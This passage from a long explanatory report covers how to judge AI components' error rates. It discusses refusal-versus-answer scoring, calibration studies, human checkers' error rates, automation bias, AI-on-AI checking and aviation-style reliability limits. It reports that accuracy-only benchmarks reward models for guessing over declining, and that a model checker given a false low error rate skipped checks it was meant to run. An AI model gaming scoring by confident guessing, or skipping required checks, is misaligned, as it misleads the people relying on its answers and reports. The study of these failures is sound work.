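Half of the questions call for refusal, which is probably far more than most components will receive. If every wrong answer carried the average penalty of 5.1, Sol would have a higher average utility than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the answerable questions, and also overall if fewer than about 9% of questions called for refusal. This estimate is rough because one model's errors may fall on questions with higher penalties than the other's. For a company whose customers nearly always ask answerable questions, this ranking isn't a good reason to choose Gemini over Sol.

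The costs are also uncertain. When 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the AI judges' ranking. The students and the AI judges therefore agreed reasonably well about which errors are worse, but the correlation doesn't show how much worse they are, and the median of 2 is an assumption. Doubling every cost would raise the confidence needed for a question with L = 9 from 70% to 84%. Six of the seven AI judges were also among the 20 models tested, although they set the costs without seeing any model's answers.

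In the main comparison, extended reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, but many people use these models with it on. Lei and colleagues tested four models both ways. Reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points but lowered the rate of correct refusals on unanswerable ones by 9 to 24 points. The utility score rose by about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, fell by 0.06 for MiMo V2.5 and hardly changed for the other two. Sol and the Gemini models weren't in this test, so their ranking with reasoning on is unknown.

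The ranking is less sensitive to C, the cost of a needless refusal. It changes little when C is between 0.5 and 4, and changes substantially only when C reaches about 16, where models that answer more often rank higher.

Instructions made a large difference. All 20 models in the main comparison received a hint to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. In a separate test, four models without the hint answered more than 70% of all questions. Adding it raised their scores by 0.07 to 0.13, while the best and worst of the 20 models were only 0.19 apart. Asking the models to consider the consequences of a wrong answer worked better than the hint for only one of the four. A team that knows how much harm its errors cause should probably tell the model instead of leaving it to estimate the harm.

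### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores higher on average than declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist because developers optimise their models for these tests, so the models learn to guess.

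Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, checked ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the benchmark that Oumi used to test AI Overviews:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error loses one point |
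|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

More accurate models won't remove the problem completely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no answer a model could find, but the model can always decline to answer them.

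### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score it. If an error loses three points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. This is UtilityBench's rule with C = 0. If errors lose no points, the instruction is to make a best guess. GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time under that instruction and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's usual caution no longer put its accuracy below o4-mini's.

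The researchers also tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and declined if its answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors but also accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the researchers stated a penalty of one point per error in the question, the method improved all four scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. The scores also improved when the stated penalty was zero, but in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

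The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but still not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below the zero they would have earned by refusing every question, unless they also used the double-answer method.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour models that guess, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those scores, because nobody trained a model under different scoring to compare. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. This is less of a problem for a component, because the company that builds it writes the instructions and can include the penalty every time.

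### How well are models calibrated?

All of these rules need a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. The questions included calculations, puzzles about moving objects, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid. A guesser who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25% confidence gets an average Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

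The study stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wasn't the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that calibration needs its own test, since the model tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The five models that did worse than a guesser are better evidence, because several of them were reasonably accurate. The only human comparison was one volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question.

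Newer models can still be badly overconfident on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 valid problems, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Letting the model choose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

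The estimates were still useful for deciding which problems to try first on a limited budget. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70.

### What fails when confidence is wrong

A component that applied the rule to estimates like these would do worse than one that refused every question. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points (L = 9) and a refusal loses 2 (C = 2), so the component should answer only when it is at least 70% confident. Sol Ultra gave an estimate of at least 70% for 26 of the 87 problems and settled 6 of those 26. A component with the same record would score 6 − (20 × 9) = −174 by answering those 26 questions and −52 by refusing them. Sol Ultra's actual failures did much less harm than this scoring implies, because it usually reported partial progress instead of a false proof.

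A team can correct for overconfidence by recording how often the component is right at each level of stated confidence, on cases like the ones it will handle. Sol Ultra settled 3 of the 8 problems it rated between 80% and 89%, so about 38% would be a better estimate for such problems, though eight cases are far too few to be sure. The model's success rate in this study was below 70% at every confidence level, so a corrected component that needed a 70% chance of being right would decline every problem.

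Models may already contain better confidence estimates than the ones they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal greatly improved its calibration. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

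A component also needs more than good calibration on average. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A scribe that states 98% confidence in every sentence is also calibrated if 98% of its sentences are right, but a reader can't use that confidence to tell which sentences to check. If medication doses make up 2% of the sentences, the scribe could get a fifth of the doses wrong and still be right in 98% of its sentences overall.

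A hospital would therefore need to measure calibration on doses separately, and might need a separate threshold for them. In the classification of remote-sensing images, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and that using a different threshold for each class can do better.

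## How often are people wrong, and does human checking help?

The invoice example in the previous section assumed that the clerk reading the declined invoices never makes mistakes. Real clerks do, so an imperfect component may be worth using if it errs less often than the people it replaces. But the people who check its output will also miss some of its errors, which matters when deciding how to check it.

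*How accurate is accurate enough?* (Elmore, 2024) describes a company that presented an AI tool for auditing documents. The tool was 90% accurate, and managers were reluctant to approve it. When Elmore asked how accurate the human auditors were, the presenters had no clear answer. Elmore, who works for a consultancy, calls this a double standard. That may be right, but if nobody has measured the auditors' accuracy, the company can't know whether the tool would be an improvement.

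### How often clerks and doctors make mistakes

Clerical error rates depend heavily on the task. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008 on how medical researchers enter data:

| Method | Share of fields wrong |
|---|---|
| Two people type the same form and a third resolves differences | 0.14% |
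| One person types the form | 0.29% |
| A machine scans the form | 0.74% |
| A person finds the information in a medical record | 6.57% |

A component that gets 2% of fields wrong makes about seven times as many errors as a typist, but less than a third as many as someone searching medical records. These comparisons rely on old studies whose results vary widely.

Experts can have much higher error rates. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed 257,671 Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018. The first reader of each mammogram found 63.7% of the cancers. Adding a second reader, with arbitration when the two disagreed, raised this to 73.9%. The study followed women for two years, so some of the missed cancers may not have been visible at screening.

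### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can improve on this comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual two readers with a process that used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them detect cancers. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

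| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found more cancers with no more false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Accuracy would barely have shown the improvement, because calculated from these figures it rose only from about 98.3% to 98.4%.

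The benefit to patients is less certain than the rise in recall suggests. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

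The trial also compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it doesn't show that AI can replace them. Another trial came closer to testing that. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by 4%, and AI alone found about as many as two radiologists.

### Should a machine have to be better than a person?

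A component that makes fewer errors than human experts can still leave some people worse off, because it may fail on cases the experts would have got right. Suppose radiologists miss 26 of every 100 cancers and a component misses 20, including 10 that the radiologists would have caught. Switching to the component helps 16 patients and harms 10. Using both would reduce the number of missed cancers to 10, if nobody dismissed a correct finding.

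A component's errors may also do more harm than a person's, because the same fault can affect every hospital that uses it. Two of the Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* raised this concern, and contrasted such a fault with a single radiologist missing a few cancers in a day.

An AI component's errors may also be harder to notice than a person's. People often judge whether a colleague knows a subject by how they talk about it, but a language model uses the right vocabulary even when its answer is wrong.

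For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent questionnaires to 500 doctors and 500 other adults in Sweden, describing medical situations and how well people currently handle them. Both groups wanted AI to be more accurate than people. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* reports that many members of the public wanted AI to miss no cases at all in serious situations such as chest pain. A system can meet that standard by classifying everyone as ill. Only 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied, so the results may not be representative.

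In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) polled staff in a Danish radiology department about the acceptable error rate for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The poll was small, with 44 respondents, who on average accepted 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. In an earlier study, human readers disagreed with experts 10% to 14% of the time, so they would have failed the standard the staff set for AI.

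Other evidence suggests that this preference is weaker when people have to make trade-offs. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked eye patients to rank ways of deciding on treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether someone checked the result, and much less about whether a human or an AI did the work. Reminders of human failings can also make AI look better, even if it is still biased, according to research described in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*.

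### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose a component has an error rate of e, and a person checks every output at a cost of c. The checker catches and corrects a share d of the errors, and each remaining error costs L. The average cost per case is:

c + e × (1 − d) × L

Without checking, it is e × L. Checking therefore pays when:

c < e × d × L

If a payroll component gets 2% of payslips wrong (e), a human check catches 70% of those errors (d), and each uncaught error costs $300 (L), the check saves money only if it costs less than $4.20 per payslip. A $2 check reduces the average cost per payslip from $6.00 to $3.80, while a $5 check raises it to $6.80. Either check leaves 0.6% of payslips wrong.

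The formula assumes that the checker never spoils a correct output. If the checker wrongly changes 1% of the correct payslips, at $300 each, these errors cost an average of $2.94 per payslip and the limit falls to $1.26. Above about 1.4%, the check does more harm than good even if it is free.

People can do worse than the model they are supervising, so adding a person doesn't always improve the result. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

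The assumption that checkers catch 70% of errors may also be optimistic. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other fields, but checkers of AI output did worse in some recent studies. The last column of the table below shows the most a payslip check could cost if it caught the same share of errors as the checkers in each study.

| Check | Share of errors caught | Highest worthwhile cost per payslip |
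|---|---|---|
| Inspection in other fields | 70–84% | $4.20–$5.00 |
| Experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% | $2.60 |
| Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients | 25–33% | $1.50–$2.00 |
| Second reader of Danish mammograms | 28% | $1.70 |

The figure for teaching videos comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings. The experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. They didn't always act on the errors they noticed, and revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The figure for patient messages comes from an earlier study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The mammography figure is the share of the first reader's missed cancers that the second reader and arbitration recovered. If both readers were equally good and their misses were independent, that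 share would have been about 64%, so some cancers are probably hard for any reader to spot.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human checking a component will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system's doubtful cases were easier to identify. That difference matters for any rule about which cases to hand to people.

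### People miss more errors when errors are rare

The share of errors a person catches isn't fixed, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they're searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Similarly, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers in routine screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer, but found them in a test where half did.

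Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people could tell them apart from everything else about as well as when targets were more common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Most of the low-prevalence experiments used target rates of 2% to 5%, the same as the error rates of components that are 95% to 98% accurate.

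The effect may be weaker in ordinary checking than in these experiments. It was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right, and checkers at work seldom get that feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, possibly because journals are more likely to publish striking results. The experiments tested visual search, so applying the results to someone reading payslips or summaries involves some guesswork.

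Adding more checkers may not solve the problem, because they may all have the same bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), groups of people labelling images also missed targets more often when targets were rarer. Pooling their judgements usually helped, but it made things worse where individuals missed more than half of the targets.

One possible remedy is to mix in short batches that contain many known errors and tell checkers how they did. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which this made people more willing to report targets afterwards. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases of this general kind improved detection no more than having two people screen each case.

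### People follow wrong advice

Checkers can also miss errors that aren't rare. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

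A missing alarm can mislead people too. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, median recall on the cancers the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Both experiments were small and contained far more AI errors than radiologists would normally see, so they show that the bias exists but not how large it is in practice.

Training may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from August 2025, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with optional advice from a language model. Half of them were offered advice containing deliberate serious errors on three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the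 training reduced the effect.

Sánchez also cites an experiment in which doctors were misled about equally by the same wrong advice whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to trust advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, so making a component's answers easier to check may also help people judge them more independently.

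### Why a better component can leave more of its errors uncaught

When a component becomes more accurate, the people checking it see fewer errors and have more reason to trust it, and both effects can lower the share of errors they catch. Suppose a component is wrong 2% of the time and checkers catch 70% of its errors, leaving errors in 0.6% of outputs. If a team halves the component's error rate to 1% and checkers still catch 70%, errors remain in 0.3% of outputs. But if checkers now catch only 40%, the figure stays at 0.6%.

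Even a perfectly rational checker would catch a smaller share. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to reveal an error. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. The checker should stop when another minute of searching costs more than it is likely to save:

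| Component's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, a better component saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until it is accurate enough to need no checking. The exact result depends on how quickly people find errors and changes somewhat under other assumptions.

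Catching a smaller share is reasonable here because the checker knows the true error rate. But if the checker believes the component is wrong 1% of the time when it is actually wrong 10% of the time, the checker saves about 12 minutes per task and lets through ten times as many errors. Including the time lost to those errors, the net loss is about 33 minutes per task.

A better component can still reduce total errors, even if people miss a larger share of those that remain. In the baggage experiment, the miss rate quadrupled, but targets became 50 times rarer, so people missed far fewer in total. However, a team may measure how well its checkers do with an early, error-prone version and wrongly assume they will do as well with a later one.

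### The futzing fraction

Checking also takes time, and with a poor enough component it can take more time than the component saves. In *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), the programmer Glyph proposed a simple test for this. To futz is to fiddle with something unproductively, and the fraction compares the time people spend prompting and checking a model with the time they would need to do the task themselves:

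futzing fraction = (W + I + C + E) ÷ (P × H)

W is the time to write a prompt, I is the time the model takes to answer, and C is the time to check the answer. E is the model's price, converted into working time. P is the probability that an answer is good enough to use, and H is how long the task takes without AI. If the result is above 1, the model wastes more time than it saves.

Glyph's example is a 45-minute task. Each attempt with the model takes about 11 minutes: 5 to write a prompt, 1 for the model to run and 5 to check the result. The price is negligible.

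| Average attempts needed | P | Total time | Futzing fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 22 minutes | 0.489 |
| 3 | 33% | 33 minutes | 0.734 |
| 4 | 25% | 44 minutes | 0.979 |
| 5 | 20% | 55 minutes | 1.224 |

Glyph considers these times extremely generous to AI and argues that people will underestimate C because they remember the occasional spectacular success better than the many short failures. Checking can also take up a senior colleague's time when a junior one can't tell that an answer is wrong.

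Some of the other assumptions are pessimistic. Glyph expects P to start at 50% and fall, which is too low for many tasks current models can do. The formula also treats a failed attempt as worthless, although fixing one wrong figure in a draft is usually quicker than starting again. With P at 90% and the other values unchanged, the fraction is 0.27, and checking would have to take about 34 minutes to cancel out the benefit. So for accurate models, the result depends mostly on the checking time.

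The same calculation can be applied to real tasks. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, in which a task takes an expert 404 minutes and reviewing a model's version takes 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. Counting only those cases as successes gives a futzing fraction of 0.72, so the expert would work about 1.4 times as fast with the model as without it. Even a perfect model couldn't make the expert more than about 3.7 times as fast unless reviewing also became quicker.

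The futzing fraction is too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the errors that checking misses. Lijo discusses an experiment in which consultants did a business task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% got the right answer. The 11.5 minutes saved were worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

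### Can another AI model do the checking?

A second model is a tempting checker because it costs little to run. At an error rate of 2% and $300 per error, a model that catches only 30% of errors saves $1.80 per case, which is probably far more than it costs. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that some British business leaders already use one AI to check another. In the survey the article draws on, 56% of respondents had made a major decision based on AI output that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

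How much an AI checker catches depends on the system. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems combined caught 93, so different systems find different errors. But their misses overlap, because if misses were independent, two systems as good as the best one would together catch about 92. The test didn't count false alarms, so it can't show how much time people would spend dismissing them.

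The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tried made them reliable at finding omissions. In the study of patient messages, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, but caught neither often. Omissions caused most of the severe errors in the medical advice that Wu and colleagues tested, so a second model may be least reliable at finding the errors that patients most need it to catch.

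An AI checker can also trust a component too much. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Its instructions valued a full check at 27 minutes and a missed error at 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the model was correctly told that 30% did, it checked thoroughly and missed nothing. When it was told 3% but the rate was still 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 cases, it described the figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

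People may still have to correct the errors a model finds. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments from SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of those, so the process fixes 64% of detectable errors. When the simulation adds ordinary human review, reviewers check only unflagged cases, so they can find errors the AI missed but not flagged errors that staff failed to correct.

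A second model isn't always worth even its low cost. In another of Lijo's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 20 briefs without an error, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then checked every line and corrected nothing. Sonnet also made no errors when it wrote the briefs alone, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

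## How low must the error rate be when failure is severe, and can that be shown?

Human and automated checks don't catch every error. A payroll component that leaves 0.6% of payslips wrong may still be worth using. The same rate would be unacceptable for an aircraft's flight controls, where one failure could kill everyone on board. Aviation and several other industries therefore permit lower failure rates for more severe failures. For the most severe failures, the limit is usually lower than testing alone can confirm.

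### Aviation's severity classes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures of aircraft systems into classes by their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a maximum probability for each class:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
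| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A failure with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, has no limit.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore required systems to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Analysing every possible failure together was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way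 have had an acceptable safety record.

The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

Besides calculating a low probability of failure, manufacturers must show the FAA that no single failure would be catastrophic. A calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't satisfy the rule if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

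### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. It sets separate limits for functions that act only occasionally, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, and for functions that act often or continuously. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists both:

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
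|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A component with a 2% error rate would fall within the numerical range for SIL 1 if it acted about once a year. But if it made one decision a minute and every error was dangerous, it would fail 1.2 times an hour, which is 120,000 times the highest rate for SIL 1. Comparing an accuracy percentage with these limits therefore requires knowing how often the component acts and what share of its errors are dangerous.

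### Error budgets

Online services, by contrast, plan for a certain number of failures. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on running large services, describes how a team sets a target, such as answering 99.999% of requests successfully each quarter. The remaining 0.001% is its error budget. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses up a fifth of the budget. The team can release new features as long as some budget remains. If failures use it up, the team stops releases while engineers make the service more reliable.

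Google doesn't aim for 100% availability because each improvement costs more than the last and users eventually stop noticing the difference. For a service with $1 million in revenue, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth at most $900 if every request has the same value.

This approach works well when failures do little harm, are noticed quickly and can be reversed, but it works badly when some failures do far more harm than others. Google gives the example of an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the problem while the app keeps running. If the app shows one person's private contacts to someone else, Google considers it appropriate to shut down the whole service, even if the number of errors is the same.

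A team could set an AI component's error budget to allow some irrelevant search results but no disclosures of private data. The team would also need a way to count wrong answers, because monitoring software can easily detect a failed request, but a wrong answer that arrives on time looks like a success.

### Why these limits fit AI components poorly

Limits on failure rates work best for parts that wear out. A manufacturer can run thousands of relays until they break and use their lifetimes to calculate how often two will fail together. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and its failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. A second copy of the software doesn't protect against these faults because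 it fails on the same inputs.

Standards therefore rely heavily on how developers build and check software. In IEC 62061, a related standard for machinery, the numerical limits apply to random hardware failures, according to the safety equipment maker Pilz's web page *IEC 62061*. For software, IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). It also highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

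The FAA's current guidance accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", which means writing down all the requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The more severe a failure would be, the more rigorous this process has to be.

An AI component is hard to fit into this process. A developer can require it to read handwritten timesheets correctly, but can't write complete rules for recognizing a handwritten 7. A reviewer also can't check the model's learned parameters line by line against the requirement. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from measured performance, the kind of evidence the standards rely on least for software.

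Good practice doesn't guarantee a good result for ordinary software either. The US National Academies warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has produced n acceptable systems in n attempts, and there is no other evidence about it, the probability that the next system will be acceptable is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%. Their 2011 review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, calls it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still don't agree on what following its recommended practices shows about a system's reliability.

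### When one failure could be ruinous

The limits also differ from the break-even error rates in earlier sections, which balance losses against gains on average. An average is a reasonable guide when losses are small and frequent, because gains from other cases offset them, but not when one loss could end the business.

Suppose a payroll company has $5 million in reserves, and a component saves it $2 million a year. Each year the component also has a 5% chance of sending a whole month's wages to the wrong accounts, which would cost $20 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the company comes out $1 million ahead on average. But the chance of at least one such failure in ten years is about 40%, and the first would bankrupt the company before later savings could make up the loss.

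An insurer that covered hundreds of similar companies could bear the risk, provided their components didn't all fail together. But if the companies all used the same model, one fault could affect many of them in the same month. The company would therefore be better off limiting the size of the loss, even if that reduced its average profit. Halving the probability would help less, because the company would still have about a 22% chance of going bankrupt within ten years.

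The average is also very uncertain when failures are rare. With a $20 million loss, the component breaks even at a 10% chance of failure per year. The company would need about 28 years without a failure to show from its own experience alone that the risk is below 10%.

### What does 98 out of 100 prove?

Even a modest accuracy claim needs more tests than people often expect. If a component gets 98 of 100 test cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 93% to 99.8%. If its true accuracy were 93%, it would get 98 or more right about one time in 40, and if it were 99.8%, it would get 98 or fewer right about as rarely. The error rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%, a range that includes both good and terrible payroll components.

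More tests narrow the interval, but slowly. With 980 correct out of 1,000, the interval is about 96.9% to 98.8%, and with 9,800 out of 10,000, it is 97.7% to 98.3%.

For rare failures, the best possible result is that no test fails. If the error rate is e, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the "rule of three":

number of failure-free tests needed ≈ 3 ÷ e

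| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 240 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The rule also works in reverse. If an agent completes the same task 20 times in a row, that rules out only failure rates above about 14%.

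A component is likely to pass such a test only if its error rate is far below the limit. Suppose the limit is one error in 10,000 and the component's true rate is half that, one in 20,000. It has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 test cases without an error. Even at one error in 100,000, it would fail about a quarter of the time.

Once a team fixes an error, its earlier test results no longer count in full. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it didn't. The same problem arises when a supplier replaces the model behind a component, because the 30,000 tests were run on the old model.

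### Why testing can't prove extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to test software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this limit would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure isn't enough to estimate the failure rate precisely.

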